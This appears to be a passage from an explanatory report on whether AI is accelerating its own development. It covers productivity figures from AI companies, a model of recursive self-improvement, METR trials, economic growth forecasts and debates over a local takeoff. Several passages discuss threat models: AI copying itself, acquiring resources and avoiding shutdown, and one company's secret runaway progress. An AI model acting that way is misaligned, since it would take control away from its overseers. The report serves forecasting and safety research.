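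AI companies report that AI has large effects on their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview chose better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. In a separate Anthropic survey, engineers thought Claude made them about four times as productive. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

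All of these figures come from companies with an interest in showing that their products are useful, and most measure only part of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. If writing code takes 60 per cent of a project's time and AI makes coding eight times as fast, the whole project goes only 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/8), or 2.1, times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the project would go 2.5 times as fast.

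Controlled trials needn't rely on people's own impressions, but they have become difficult to run. In a trial with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) began a larger trial that August but now considers its results unreliable, because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those developers may benefit most from AI, so the trial probably understates the speed-up. Their refusal suggests that the tools improved, or at least that developers came to value them, but it doesn't show how much faster developers work with them.

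#### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how much AI would have to help researchers for progress to accelerate without more staff or computers. They multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research.** This is the ratio λ/β in the research equation. Algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they take it to be about 1.
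- **The effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities.** They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points.
- **The effect of greater ability on research effort.** Nobody has measured this well.

If the first two estimates are right, progress accelerates by itself when each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent. At that rate, an improvement of 4.5 points would roughly double research effort, which would eventually double the efficiency of algorithms again.

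Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic's survey to estimate the current effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If Claude now makes engineers four times as productive, each point added about 9 per cent to their productivity, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. This is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. AI would have had to make researchers roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

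The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates vary widely. The table shows the results of the same method for several of these estimates, assuming that research effort still triples each year. It also includes the smaller speed-ups, of 1.4 to 2 times, that technical workers reported in a METR survey. Each number is the further improvement, in per cent, that follows from a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself when the number is above 1.

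| Yearly improvement in algorithms | AI makes research 1.4 times as productive | 2 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

With the main estimates, a 1 per cent improvement leads to a further 0.56 per cent, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. So AI could already be adding a good deal to progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. The only calculation in which a 1 per cent improvement leads directly to more than a further 1 per cent uses both the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress and a speed-up that Cunningham and colleagues doubt.

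But an average over 16 points may hide a recent change. If the first eight points had made researchers no more productive and the last eight had made them four times as productive, each of the last eight would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

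OpenAI's 100-fold figure may be evidence in the other direction. If companies are putting much more AI computing into research, total research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year. If it grew ninefold a year while algorithms still improved only threefold, the return to research would be 0.5, and the threshold would rise to about 31 per cent per point.

Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two METR researchers who worked on the paper, call the calculation very loose. In a July note for METR (2026), they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies have much of the evidence that would decide between the forecasts, and they could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

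#### What an acceleration would look like from outside

Researchers can also look for an acceleration in AI's abilities, but they need to know how fast those abilities would improve without one. Computing for training has grown four- to fivefold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective computing grows 12- to 15-fold, which implies a gain of about 16 to 18 points a year on Epoch's index. Claude models took more than a year to gain 16 points, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. Growth in computing and better algorithms can therefore explain those scores without AI speeding up its own development, though the scores cover only one company's models.

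METR's time horizons have become less useful for deciding between forecasts because AI is becoming too capable for the tests to measure. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks that take people at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what its existing tasks can measure. If one forecast implied a horizon of 20 hours and another implied 100, METR might report "at least 16 hours" in both cases, so the result would give little reason to prefer either forecast. Longer tasks would solve this, but researchers have to pay people to complete them for comparison.

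METR has also tested AI on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contributors had already made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, an average gain of about 4.4 per cent each. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took human contributors about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. The models made only small contributions, whereas people would have gained about 4 per cent for $10,000, by the same rough estimate.

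How much a program has already been improved may explain part of this. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI research agents to robots that can pick only the apples on the lower branches. Such a robot fills baskets quickly when it first enters an orchard, but it leaves the higher apples for people. Similarly, an AI that dramatically improves an untouched program may add little to one that experts have refined for months. An intelligence explosion depends on whether better models can find harder improvements fast enough to replace the easy ones they have already made.

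AI may also speed up only some parts of AI development. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. If these programs already use half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double their speed. Research would accelerate for a while and then slow down unless AI also improved something else.

Even a lasting acceleration might stay within computing. AI learns most easily where it can check its answers, as in mathematics and programming, and better algorithms may help it less with messier work. An AI company could make very rapid progress on its research tests while AI made little difference to hospitals and law firms. In that case, Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo would be right about the feedback in AI research, and Narayanan and Kapoor about its effect on the economy, at least until the new abilities carried over to other kinds of work.

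A survey from August 2025 offers a clearer test. METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective computing, which counts both computers and algorithms, would begin to grow three times as fast by 2029. The median answers were 20 per cent for experts and 8 per cent for superforecasters. If this happens, the likelihood ratio will be 2.5 in the experts' favour, but otherwise it will be only 92/80, or 1.15, in the superforecasters' favour. Tripling the growth rate is a large change, since computing that now grows 12-fold a year would grow about 1,700-fold.

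### Productivity and world output

Economists have found little effect of AI on output so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years.

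The executives expect small gains, but even these exceed Acemoglu's forecast. They expect productivity to rise by 1.4 per cent in three years, or nearly 0.5 per cent a year, while he estimated at most 0.66 per cent over a decade. If they are right and AI raises productivity across the economy by as much as in their firms, the gain will pass his ten-year figure in about a year and a half. The comparison is rough because Acemoglu's measure of productivity includes capital as well as labour, and executives may be thinking only of output per worker. Still, economists could reject his forecast long before they could tell whether growth will become explosive.

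*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that published forecasts of the extra growth from AI over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 per cent a year. By 2035, the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts would be nearly a quadrillion dollars. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists less extreme figures, including 1.5 per cent from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 per cent from the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek.

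How soon growth figures could confirm such a forecast depends on how much growth varies anyway. Suppose booms and recessions typically move it by 2 percentage points from one year to the next. An average over n years is then uncertain by about 2/√n points. If a forecaster wants the extra growth to be at least twice this uncertainty, the wait is:

years = (4 ÷ extra growth in percentage points)²

| Extra growth each year | Years before it stands out |
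|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1,600 |
| 1.5 points | 7 |
| 2.8 points | 2 |
| 30 points | Less than one |

The calculation assumes that the extra growth begins immediately and that nothing else changes the average. In practice the wait would be longer, because economists would also have to rule out other causes, as they did when trying to explain the productivity jump of the 1920s. Growth figures are therefore a good test of explosive growth once it has started, but they can't easily distinguish a small effect from none.

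Output may also miss some of AI's benefits, because it counts only what people pay, and they pay little or nothing for many uses of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots, and estimated from the answers that the benefit to users is much larger than AI companies' revenue. This weakens the argument that AI must be nearly useless because output has hardly changed. It doesn't help a forecast of explosive growth in gross world product, because that growth would have to appear in the output figures.

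Slow growth also has many possible explanations. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists several from a survey of forecasters, including the long delays after earlier general-purpose technologies, the uneven spread of gains between industries, and shortages of infrastructure. Each is reasonable, but electricity and many less important inventions had little effect on output in their first few years, so slow early growth can't show which of them AI resembles. Anyone who explains today's figures by a delay should also say how long they expect the delay to last.

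Hanson's forecast is even harder to test against current growth. Erdil used past growth phases to estimate a 14 per cent chance of a new phase within about 40 years, or roughly 0.4 per cent a year. If that estimate is right, there is a 96 per cent chance that no new phase will begin in a given ten years, so a decade without one would count very little against it.

In each group surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median forecast is US growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with around 2 per cent in official and private forecasts. When asked to assume that AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts expect growth of only about 4 per cent. They disagree mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will come.

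Two economists could agree that AI has passed every test of ability and still disagree about economic growth. To resolve this, they would need evidence on what happens after AI becomes able to do a job, such as how quickly firms use it for that job and what their former employees do instead. The software industry is a useful early case because AI already does much of the coding, though firms can copy and test code far more easily than they can reorganise a hospital.

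### How widely companies share the lead

Two measures bear on the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over a local takeoff. Researchers can count how often the lead passes from one company to another, and measure how many months pass before someone releases an equally good open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Hanson's view implies that the lead should keep changing hands and that the delay should stay short. In a local takeoff, one company would keep the lead while its rivals fell further behind.

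A close race today is only weak evidence for Hanson's view, because Yudkowsky expects the leader to pull away after AI becomes good at improving itself. Suppose the probability of a close race before that point is 90 per cent if Hanson is right and 75 per cent if Yudkowsky is right. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2 in Hanson's favour. The evidence would be much stronger if the race stayed close after AI had begun to do most AI research.

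The length of a lead in months can also be misleading, because the same lead means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and one company is three months ahead. Its algorithms are then about 1.3 times as good as its rival's. If AI makes progress ten times as fast at both companies, the same three-month lead makes them about 16 times as good. To test Hanson's claim, forecasters therefore need to compare what the systems can do as well as when each appeared.

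Anthropic and OpenAI both report using AI heavily in their own research, so the feedback that Yudkowsky worried about has begun in more than one place. This fits Hanson's expectation that many groups would share such advances. But the reports don't show that the feedback is equally strong at both companies, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power if progress accelerates.

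The NanoGPT contest is a small example of the kind of progress Hanson has in mind. Many contributors built on each other's published work, and no single change accounted for most of the 33-fold improvement. But the contest required people to share their methods, while AI companies can keep theirs secret. Hanson's examples of innovation spreading from farmer to farmer therefore fit the contest better than they fit those companies.

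Secrecy also makes rankings of public models less reliable. A company with a much better system might use it only for its own research, while its public models stayed level with its rivals'. Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and their co-authors agree that a secret burst of progress would be dangerous, and they want companies to tell the public what their systems can do. Such disclosure would also make a local takeoff easier to detect before it was over.

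### Attempts by opponents to agree on tests

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. Eleven "concerned" participants, all specialists, began with a median estimate of 25 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100. The eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, put it at 0.1 per cent. Over eight weeks the two groups read, argued and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds.

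The two groups changed their minds very little. The concerned group's estimate fell to 20 per cent and the sceptics' rose to 0.12 per cent. Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A typical pair from opposite groups expected the answer to reduce their disagreement from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5 per cent. Economic effects before 2030 and many measures of AI's abilities were not strong tests either, although people often argue about them.

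Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how much the answer to a fairly good question could change each group's estimate. A sceptic starts with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and considers an event with a 20 per cent chance of happening. The sceptic's estimate would rise to about 3.4 per cent if the event happened and fall to 0.4 per cent if it didn't. These figures imply that the event has a 67 per cent chance if AI will cause a catastrophe and about 20 per cent if it won't, a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. For a concerned participant, a different event with the same 20 per cent chance might lower the estimate from 25 to about 6 per cent, while the estimate would rise to about 30 per cent if that event didn't happen.

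The two groups mostly differed on which questions would matter most. Sceptics cared more about whether AI sought power or whether new lethal technologies appeared, while concerned participants cared more about progress in making AI do what people want. Evidence that one group considered important could therefore fail to persuade the other.

The project was about catastrophe rather than economic growth, but much of the same dispute over method arose. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the precedent that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary thought this need not reflect a preference for theory, since anyone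 who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen.

Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in almost all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of their disagreement was therefore about what happens after AI becomes very capable, as it is among economists who forecast growth.

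The joint essay in Asterisk came out of a similar attempt. In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini later drafted the essay, and all six contributors revised it until they could agree on it.

Both sides thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. They also would not be surprised if AI still failed at ordinary tasks in 2029, such as reliably booking a flight through a normal website. High test scores and failures of this kind therefore can't do much to decide between them. Both sides expected that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029. If it does, both will have been wrong, but the result will favour the side that gave it the higher probability.

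Forecasters disagree about what AI's test scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can fix the software faults in a test without being ready to replace a software engineer, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that tests exaggerate AI's usefulness, but think some tests of research ability are good evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

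The contributors came closest to a decisive test when they discussed "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as the best humans and do virtually everything they do. Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can build it in a laboratory, because it would need long experience of the real world. They accept that if anyone develops and deploys it within a decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. If strong AGI doesn't exist in 2035, that would count against the earlier dates, though how strongly depends on how much probability each forecaster gave to later dates.

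The contributors also said they were working on measures that could distinguish the two futures sooner. A reader of the essay asked what each side would conclude if AI did 60 to 70 per cent of AI research by 2027 but people still had to supply the new ideas. In the weak-link model, even infinitely fast AI that did 70 per cent of the tasks could speed up research at most 3.3-fold with an elasticity of 0.5, or 1.5-fold with the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software. Both sides expect something like this before strong AGI, so reaching 70 per cent would not show which side is right. They would learn more from watching the remaining 30 per cent. Kokotajlo's forecast requires AI to take over those tasks too within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep finding work that AI can't do reliably.
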